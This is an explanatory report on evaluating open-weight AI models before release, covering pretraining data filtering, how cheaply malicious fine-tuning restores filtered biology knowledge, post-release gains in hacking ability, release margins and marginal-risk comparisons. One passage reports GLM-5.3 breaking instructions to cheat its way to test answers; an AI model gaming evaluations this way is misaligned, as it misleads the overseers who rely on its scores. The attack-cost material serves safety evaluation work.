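*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to OpenAI's approach but applies it to a different kind of system. A biological foundation model learns from biological sequences such as DNA instead of ordinary text, so it can't hold a conversation or coach a novice, but it may help a specialist predict what a change to an organism would do. The researchers studied Evo 2, whose developers had left potentially dangerous data out of its training. They found that fine-tuning might restore some of the missing ability. Even without fine-tuning, the model's internal activity could be used to predict some harmful properties about as well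 as a model trained without the filtering. These results are another reason to test modified models, but they are little evidence of how much a chat model would help a beginner.

Outsiders usually have to wait for a model's release, and few have a training system comparable to OpenAI's or a seven-figure computing budget. They also can't reproduce the study exactly, because OpenAI withheld the tuned weights and described its training only in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

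The gpt-oss result can't replace tests of newer models. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and reports that it outperformed GPT-5.5 on real tasks from its own businesses. GPT-5.5 is a closed model that had beaten every expert on SecureBio's virology test in April. Amazon's tasks range from retail to chip design and don't directly test biology, where Ergo may be weaker. But fine-tuning Ergo would start from a much more capable model than gpt-oss was in 2025. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach "High", and developers would then need new approaches, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

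## Checking whether built-in safeguards survive further training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Later, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore calls filtering dangerous material out of the training data an intuitive countermeasure. If the model was never trained on the material, removing its refusals would reveal little, and an attacker would have to find the material and train the model on it.

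Pretraining data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject before pretraining. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for someone with the weights to undo a safeguard, and researchers usually measure it by the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs. The blog post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* compares making a model tamper-resistant to building a clock that its owner can never set to a certain number, even with a toolkit.

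Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have a poor record. The preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claimed that attackers could not remove its safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The published version claimed only "hundreds of steps". *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack and found that defences of this type largely failed.

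### What Deep Ignorance tested

The best-known evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They left the data unfiltered for one model and removed documents about dual-use biology for the others. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second AI model in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

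O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

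The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Someone who adapts a filtered model for a harmless purpose is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

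Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models used these passages about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Their argument is convincing for isolated facts, but less so for a novice who finds a technical paper and can't follow it. A capable model might explain the paper and help apply it, and multiple-choice questions don't measure that ability. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, much of the improvement in biology came from web browsing, so a serious attacker would probably use browsing too.

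The resistance to fine-tuning is also less impressive when measured in money instead of steps. O'Brien and colleagues themselves call 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens "not a very large amount". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

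Getting the text may be much harder than paying for the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to require scarcer expertise. But they acknowledge that nobody has established how good the text must be for the attack to work.

### Halving the biology data in gpt-oss

The result for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a much larger model, was less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues tested whether halving some of its biology data had mattered by comparing it with o4-mini, which performed about as well on general tests but had not had its biology data cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, and gpt-oss then did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. If the missing data had made a large difference, it should have done noticeably worse.

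This comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the two models differed in other ways and OpenAI did not report training a second gpt-oss on the full data. It also concerns the halved datasets, so it provides little evidence about the separate filter for hazardous material.

Removing half of the documents on a subject is much weaker than removing all of them, because the rest may teach most of the same things. A more controlled experiment in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) suggests the size of the difference. The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on data that was only half labelled. They filtered out labelled documents on subjects such as virology, but the unlabelled half stayed in. The resulting models predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training.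 The researchers' own method, which steers each subject into a removable part of the network, reduced that figure to 60%. They suggest that developers could delete those parts before publishing the weights.

Wallace and colleagues conclude from the gpt-oss comparison that reducing the biology data brought no easy gain in safety, but also that an attacker may gain little by training the model on more biology. The second conclusion is reasonable for the kind of data that OpenAI halved, since the cut removed little capability that further training could restore. It is weaker for specialised material that was in neither model's training data.

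### Models of DNA and proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological foundation models. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from its training data. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users had already fine-tuned the excluded data back into the first Evo model, and that few other biological design tools have any such safeguard.

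*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters. The results depended on the ability being tested:

- **Predicting viral sequences.** Researchers fine-tuned the model on some species in a group and tested it on another that they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours of processor time, it predicted the held-back species about as well as harmless DNA. It transferred much less to more distantly related viruses. In one family, 1,000 steps reduced the average error measure by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.
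- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 processor-hours of fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.
- **Using what was already there.** Without fine-tuning Evo 2, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to its internal activity. This predicted the effects of mutations with a correlation of 0.159, so some of the ability that filtering was meant to prevent had never gone.

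The same approach predicted how harmful influenza strains were to mice with a correlation of up to 0.46. That figure comes from the best of many layers in the network and from only 332 test records. An ordinary language model with no training on DNA reached about 0.26, so Evo 2's training on DNA explains only part of the result.

The tests measured prediction, and none of them involved designing a virus. The correlations for mutations are also weak, even after fine-tuning. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, describes Evo 2's predictive abilities as too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised today. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the filter was fragile than that Evo 2 was dangerous.

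Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a smaller recovery. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. It predicted the new sequences slightly better than a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also tested whether it could identify mutations that help a virus evade antibodies, for a virus that was not in its training data. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

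Neither study could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so neither could measure how much ability the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at UK AISI, solved this by training matched pairs of protein models, one with viral data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 processor-hours and cost $47 to $79.

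This result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but it may not apply to chat models. The sequences the researchers needed were mostly public and already in a form the models could learn from. Teaching a chat model to guide a novice through laboratory work would require explanations and practical experience, which are harder to collect.

### Whether the results carry over to very large models

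Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Experiments on models of several smaller sizes show two trends, and they don't both favour the developer.

Filtering tends to have a larger initial effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters.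 They suggest that small models mainly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger models learn more from specialised text and so lose more when it is missing.

The effect of model size on the amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less, as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. The studies differed in design, since Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. A developer extrapolating to a trillion parameters would have to decide which trend to follow.

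*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about 1 billion parameters. After 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) used about 3,000 times as many tokens. The two studies used different models and filters, but they also used different tests, since *Deep Ignorance* measured whether its models could answer questions.

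Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence by adjusting the model at intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Recovery now took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as before but still only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. Even after the model caught up at predicting medical text, it did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. A developer who reported only one of these measures could make the same safeguard look either weak or fairly durable.

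There are other reasons for caution about very large models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the models scored 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and did not train them to hold conversations. A much larger model might infer missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn, learn more from the few documents that a filter missed, or make better use of papers that an attacker supplied. Roland and colleagues warn that when dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Roland's team also doesn't know whether the later stages of training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

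### The price of an attack

Tests of tamper resistance can support a statement about the resources an attacker would need. Based on Maiwald and colleagues' reading of *Deep Ignorance*, such a statement might be, "Recovering this model's performance on these questions took up to 305 million tokens of specialised text and about $50 of computing at 2026 prices." This applies to one model size and one set of attacks, and it omits the cost of obtaining the text and hiring someone who can do the work.

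The true minimum cost could be lower than even this figure, because a successful attack shows only what the testers paid, and somebody else may find a cheaper way. A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work with one budget. Maiwald and colleagues list several kinds of untried attack that might cost less. As more people test a safeguard, the lowest known cost can only stay the same or fall.

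Whether a price is high enough to stop an attacker depends on which attacker the developer's rule-out claim covers. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure computing budget for gpt-oss, and $1 million would pay for 20,000 runs at $50 each. The computing needed per token rises roughly in proportion to model size, so a run on a model 100 times larger would cost about $5,000 if the same amount of text were enough. That might stop a hobbyist, but not the attacker OpenAI assumed. The cost of good data would be a bigger obstacle, although $200,000 would also fit within a seven-figure budget.

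Filtering offers more protection against casual misuse, because someone who only removes the refusals gets a model that still lacks the knowledge. That protection ends once somebody restores the knowledge and publishes the result, so a developer still has to put a filtered model through malicious fine-tuning, with search tools and the best data it can obtain.

Further training to remove safeguards also gets easier after release. Cheaper processors and more efficient training reduce the computing bill, and AI agents that write and run code reduce the expertise needed. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that such agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying biological AI tools. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a small GovAI case study in which a non-expert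 used Anthropic's Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2. This weakens the assumption that only a machine learning specialist could attempt it, but one case can't show how often it would work or whether the result would be useful to an attacker.

A developer should therefore record the date of its estimate and allow for the price to fall. Access to data may be easier to control than access to computing or expertise. Maiwald and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that their protein models needed data from a viral family to predict that family well. Restricting access could work for sensitive data that laboratories have not yet published, but most of the data relevant to protein models is already public.

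## Allowing for gains after release

Tools, software and training methods keep improving after a model's release, so a score from release day tends to understate what people will be able to do with the same weights a year later.

Malicious fine-tuning before release measures only the part of this gain that the developer can achieve with the methods and money it has at the time. The developer has to estimate the rest and allow for it. Most of the evidence on the size of such gains comes from coding and hacking, where a computer can check the results and several teams have tested the same models.

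### Two models from one base

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the new model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both models use the same base model and every gain came from post-training, which is all training after pretraining. Comparing the two is therefore close to a natural experiment in how much a well-equipped laboratory can improve an existing model.

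| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce vulnerabilities in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete long tasks through a computer's command line | 4.6% | 28.3% | 23.7 |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks on hardened software, with credit for partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% | 30.0 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Develop working attacks | 4.5% (39 of 869 tasks) | 15.0% (130 of 869) | 10.5 |
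| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very difficult academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% | 7.8 |

The gain varies a great deal between tests, partly because GLM-5.2 already solved more than three-quarters of CyberGym and could gain at most 22.8 points there. A developer who relied on CyberGym alone might have allowed for a gain of seven or eight points, which would have been far too little for ExploitBench, where the score more than doubled.

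Z.ai got these gains mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful approaches more likely. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company expanded this training and gave the model more simulated workspaces to practise in. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. It deliberately added tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but it didn't intend the much larger improvement in exploiting them. Z.ai said the ability "developed faster than we expected". If a laboratory can't forecast the effect of its own training, nobody should be very confident in forecasts of what strangers will do with published weights.

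The scores in the table are Z.ai's own. The notes to the model card describe in detail how Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 but mostly don't give the settings for GLM-5.2, so changes in the testing may account for some of the difference. Outside evidence suggests that most of it is real:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute evaluated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code and found it more than twice that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.
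- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found in tests for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, that the model could build complete attacks without human help.
- CAISI scored a different model, Kimi K3, at 32% on ExploitBench. Z.ai's card gives it 32.2%, which suggests that Z.ai ran that test in a fairly standard way.

The comparison is still a limited guide to what an attacker could do. Two months is the time between the announcements, and Z.ai may have begun the extra training earlier. It also had its own data, staff and training systems. But another team also got a large gain from further training. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes OpenAegis, a model built by training Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on cybersecurity work. The training raised the CyberGym score from 29.6% to 58.1%, with the same tools and a one-hour limit per task.

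### Tools, software and computing time

People can also get more from a model without changing its weights, for example by giving it tools such as a search engine or a program for running code. GLM-5.3 scored 62.5% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a score of 42.3%, apparently without them. The figures probably come from different testers, so tools may not explain the whole difference. Anyone who tests a model without tools should expect users to add them on the day of release, and better ones as they appear.

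Agent software, which divides a job into steps, passes them to the model and checks the results, can matter just as much. Tencent (2026) tested Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 in Xuanwu Atuin, a system in which several specialised AI agents analyse code, build attacks and review each other's work. The model scored 84.0% on CyberGym, 15.3 points more than the 68.7% Z.ai had reported for it in Claude Code, a general coding tool. The better software brought GLM-5.1 almost level with GLM-5.3's later score in Claude Code.

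Tencent then repeated the test with GLM-5.2. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 8.5 points higher than GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 84.8% in Tencent's system, only 0.8 points higher than GLM-5.1. Adding the gain from the newer model to the gain from the better software would have given a prediction of 92.5%. The software may already have made up for the older model's weaknesses, or the remaining tasks may be very hard. Either way, a developer who measures the gain from each source separately and adds them up will probably allow for too large a gain.

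The effect of computing time can be larger still. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, with the same weights, reproduced 36.6% of vulnerabilities on a budget of 2 million tokens and 76.2% on 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million would have reported less than half the rate the model reached with the larger budget. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 50 million would cost about $23.

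Budgets matter less when the aim is to compare models. UK AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. So a ranking can stay the same under a change of budget that would invalidate an absolute score. But a capability threshold is an absolute level, so a developer comparing a score with one needs to know how much the score would rise with more computing.

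Extra computing eventually stops raising a model's score. In UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although it could use up to 100 million tokens. On ExploitGym, extra time helped less than extra training. Tripling the time limit from two hours to six raised GLM-5.2's total from 29 tasks to 39, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours. Scores on written questions may stop rising sooner. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks when a model can spend 16,000 tokens on reasoning. Running the model at several budgets before release can show whether its score has levelled off. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it isn't yet an estimate of the model's ceiling.

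### New data and stronger teachers

A user can give a model trained in 2026 a paper published in 2027 by pasting it into the prompt or training the model on it. New data can also come from other models, as it did when Z.ai's agents built practice tasks for GLM-5.3. A developer can test how well its model uses information that is available now, but not information that doesn't yet exist, which is one reason a gain from new data is harder to bound than a gain from more computing.

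Models can also improve through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. This is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. But distillation is routine, and someone who downloads weights today can later train them on the answers of closed models that don't exist yet, so the model's potential depends partly on other companies' future products.

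### How far the gains carry over to biology

All the large gains described above are in coding and hacking. UK AISI warns against drawing inferences about other abilities from its results, which cover only hacking. There is good reason to expect smaller gains in biology, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can judge thousands of attempts automatically, which is much easier in hacking than in laboratory work. A developer can still write biology questions with known answers, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but most of the improvement there came from removing refusals and adding web browsing.

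GLM-5.3's scores on academic questions also suggest that its training didn't teach it much science. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a score of 91.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 91.4% for GLM-5.2. There was little room for improvement on that test, but the newsletter also describes GLM-5.3's results on other tests of general knowledge as less impressive than its coding.

The gain of 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools is harder to dismiss, since that exam covers many academic subjects. The model may have become better at searching, keeping track of a long task and checking its own work, which would also help someone using it to plan an experiment. Distillation could pass on laboratory knowledge more directly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing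 protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. An open-weight model could learn some of this from a closed model's answers without anybody running an experiment. The closed model's operator can block dangerous questions, but has little reason to block a question about why an ordinary cell culture died, since such questions look harmless and usually are.

It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 30-point gain on ExploitBench to a virology test, or to assume that the gain in biology is zero. The weights of both GLM models are public, so a laboratory with suitable computers could remove the refusals from each and run the same biology tests on both. That would show how much two months of general post-training added in biology for this pair of models. It would be weaker evidence of how much an attacker could gain by deliberately training the model on biology.

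### A rule for the release margin

The release margin is the distance that a developer requires between the measured score and the threshold. A simple rule is to release the weights only if:

*score + test error + expected gain < threshold*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 38% on a biology test with an error of 5 points, and the threshold is 54%. The developer expects the score to rise by 12 points over the next year. The total is 38 + 5 + 12 = 55, which is above the threshold, so the developer should not release the weights, even though the raw score is 16 points below it.

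The score should come from the model after malicious fine-tuning. Otherwise the allowance for later gains also has to include everything that fine-tuning would reveal, which makes the total little more than a guess. The developer should also avoid counting a gain twice. For example, if the testers already gave the model a good search tool, the allowance should cover only what a better one would add.

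**Test error.** An allowance of five points roughly covers chance error alone on a test of 250 questions. With a score of 38%, the one-sided 95% margin is about 5.1 points on 250 independent questions and about 2.5 on 1,000. Using the smaller margin, the total in the example would fall to 52.5, which passes. A developer whose model fails by one point may therefore be able to settle whether it passes by writing more questions. Choosing questions carefully can also help. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a set of 200 CyberGym tasks, chosen to represent the full 1,507, on which four models' scores came within one percentage point of their scores on the full set.

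Adding questions to a test doesn't correct errors that affect all of it, such as poor prompts or hidden refusals. These errors usually make the score too low, but a score can also be too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 breaking instructions to reach some of its answers. On a biology test, a model that found the answer key would look more dangerous than it is, and the developer might withhold its weights unnecessarily. Testers should read a sample of the model's working before they rely on any score, high or low.

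**Expected gain.** Using the average expected gain is too lenient when the decision is irreversible. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be 4 points or 20. The average is 12, so the model in the example would pass with a threshold of 56, but there would be an even chance of its score later reaching 58. For published weights, it makes more sense to use a high estimate, such as a gain that the developer thinks the model has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Kaur's rule for weighing the two possible errors can help the developer decide how small that chance should be.

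### Choosing the allowance and the time span

A developer can base the allowance on how much earlier models gained after release. It could test a year-old open-weight model with the tools and software available at its release, then again with the best available now. Tencent made this kind of comparison for hacking with GLM-5.1 and found a gain of 15.3 points from software alone. A developer would need the equivalent for biology, preferably for several models, because a single comparison can't show how much gains vary. The allowance would also need to include gains from further training, which comparing models such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 can help to estimate.

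The right allowance also depends on whom the rule-out claim covers. Even a claim that covers only people with a small budget should allow for gains that take a laboratory like Z.ai to achieve, because these people can download a version that someone else has improved, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. Z.ai itself made GLM-5.3 available to everyone about two months after GLM-5.2.

A claim that covers a longer period needs a larger allowance for gains. In the example, 11 points remain below the threshold after adding the test error to the model's score. If gains arrived at a steady one point a month, the claim would hold for 11 months, one month short of the year the developer wanted. A two-year claim would need an allowance of 24 points, so the model would have to score below 25%. Real gains are unlikely to be so steady. They may come fastest in the first few months, as people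 apply existing tools and methods to the new model, and then jump again when somebody invents a better method.

Weights stay available forever, but there is a case for allowing for only a year or two of gains, because attackers will eventually prefer a newer model. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, and CAISI found that Kimi K3, released in July, outperformed it. At that pace, few people will still be trying to improve a 2026 model in 2029. But this argument holds only if other developers keep publishing stronger weights. If they all applied a strict margin, the older models would remain the best available, and people would have more reason to keep improving them.

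Developers have written margins into their safety policies, though mostly with hosted models in mind. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These margins only have to last until the next test, when the developer of a hosted model can still add safeguards, but a margin for published weights has to last for the whole period the claim covers.

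Tse and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured ability than a hosted one. They also recommend testing again after any material change in training data, post-training or tools, so GLM-5.2's results could not have replaced tests of GLM-5.3. But they leave the size of the margin to "holistic judgment", which takes account of the likely users, the setting and society's ability to withstand harm. These considerations are sensible, but they don't let an outsider check whether a particular release kept to the margin, and a developer under commercial pressure could always conclude that the margin was wide enough.

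### When the margin forbids everything

A large enough allowance rules out every model. With a threshold of 54% and a test error of 5 points, an allowance of 24 points would exclude any model that scored 25% or more, which is the score expected from guessing on a test with four options per question. The rule would then block the release of a model with no knowledge of biology, so it would no longer measure danger. The gain on ExploitBench was 30 points, so an allowance of 24 points is plausible.

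A developer can check the rule by applying it to a small, old model that nearly everyone agrees is harmless. If that model fails, the developer should change the test or the allowance before using the rule on any other model. The allowance should also depend on the model, since a very small one may have little to gain from further training. A low score alone doesn't show that a model has little to gain. GLM-5.2 scored only 4.6% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but it was a strong model taking a very hard test, and GLM-5.3 scored six times as much.

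Developers can also shrink the allowance by trying some of the likely improvements themselves before release. Suppose the developer in the example spends another month training the model on biology and gives it better software. The score rises from 38% to 44%, and repeated attempts to raise it further barely help. The developer might then reasonably cut the allowance for later gains from 12 points to 4. The total is 44 + 5 + 4 = 53, so the model passes even though its measured score is higher than before. If the score had instead reached 50% and was still climbing, the developer would have learned that the original allowance was too small.

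The allowance is speculative, and developers whose models fail even after this work may object to it. But leaving it out amounts to predicting that nobody will get anything more from the weights, which the results for the GLM models make very hard to believe. A developer that thinks the benefits of a release justify more risk should argue openly for a higher threshold, where others can dispute the trade-off, instead of lowering its estimate of future gains.

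## Comparing the model with what is already available

A developer whose model fails the margin rule may still argue for release on the grounds that people can already download a model just as capable. The rule limits absolute risk, the total risk at a given level of ability, whatever else is available. The developer's argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow.

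The argument is strongest when the two models are equivalent. Suppose a model able to help a novice make a dangerous virus has been online for six months, and thousands of people have copies. A second developer then finishes a model that is no better at biology, no cheaper to run and no easier to retrain. An attacker who wants this kind of help can already get it, so withholding the second model prevents no attacks, but it deprives legitimate users of whatever else the model does well. Irreversibility doesn't count against the second release in the usual way, because nobody can recall the first model either.

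Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare, and depend too much on circumstances, for anyone to estimate absolute risk reliably. A tester can compare two models by giving both the same questions, without knowing how high a model must score before it could enable a novice to succeed.

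### From the 2024 debate to company policies

This way of judging open models became prominent in February 2024, when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing their marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst would name the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and then show what open models add. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete, including the one on biological weapons. For example, an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people could also find such information on the internet.

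They concluded that the evidence was too weak to settle the question, not that the risk was low. They did find that open models added considerable risk for one kind of misuse, sexual images of real people made without their consent. They also acknowledged that the framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

The American government took a similar approach that July. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risks from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already published. NTIA recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, but warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise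 to distribute another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive too late.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is more cautious. It calls this "one approach", describes it as complex in practice and warns that small increases in risk can add up.

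By then, companies had written the idea into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published policies in October 2025 took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a "High" model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A developer probably could not meet the last condition with published weights, since anyone can remove the safeguards that come with them.

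Meta's policy went further, treating a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading of that rule, if two companies published equally dangerous models, neither would qualify.

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standardised testing for models at the same level, and lighter measures for models well below it. This saves effort on weak models, but a model can be well behind the best closed models and still be dangerous. If an open model in late 2026 matched the capabilities that had worried closed developers in 2025, it might qualify for lighter testing because the best closed models had improved since then. Tse and colleagues also set absolute limits, but a developer that tests less is less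 likely to notice that a model has crossed one.

### How the comparison decides the answer

Suppose a new open-weight model scores 43% on a biology test after malicious fine-tuning. The invented figures below show how much the model appears to add in five comparisons.

| Compared with | Score | Apparent gain in points | Likely error in estimating what the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using a search engine without AI | 15% | 28 | Too high, because other AI models already give some of this help |
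| A closed model with its safeguards on | 20% | 23 | Too high if attackers can get past the safeguards |
| The best open model as shipped | 31% | 12 | Too high, because an attacker could tune that model too |
| The best open model after full tuning | 40% | 3 | Small, if the testers tuned both models equally well |
| A closed model without safeguards | 50% | −7 | Too low, because the public can't get this version |

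A critic could cite the first row to call the release a large step towards a weapon, while the developer could cite the last row to say that the release adds nothing.

Comparing the new model with an untuned open model overstates how much the new model adds to what is already available. A small gap is therefore still reassuring, as it was for gpt-oss. A large gap is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning the open model might close it. When full tuning is impractical, testers can use a simpler substitute. For example, Wallace and colleagues estimated how much browsing would help an open model by testing a Perplexity search product that was apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

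A developer that tunes rival models has an incentive to work harder on them than on its own model, since this shrinks the gap between them. Readers should therefore check that the new model received at least as much effort as the rivals.

Comparing a new release with a closed model whose safeguards have been removed makes the release look safer than it is, because normally only the closed model's developer can remove them. The non-refusing version of o3 that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss gives a reasonable upper limit on what attackers could get from o3, including by splitting a dangerous question into innocent-looking ones. But few attackers would reach that limit, and those who tried would risk losing their accounts. Someone with an open model's weights faces neither problem.

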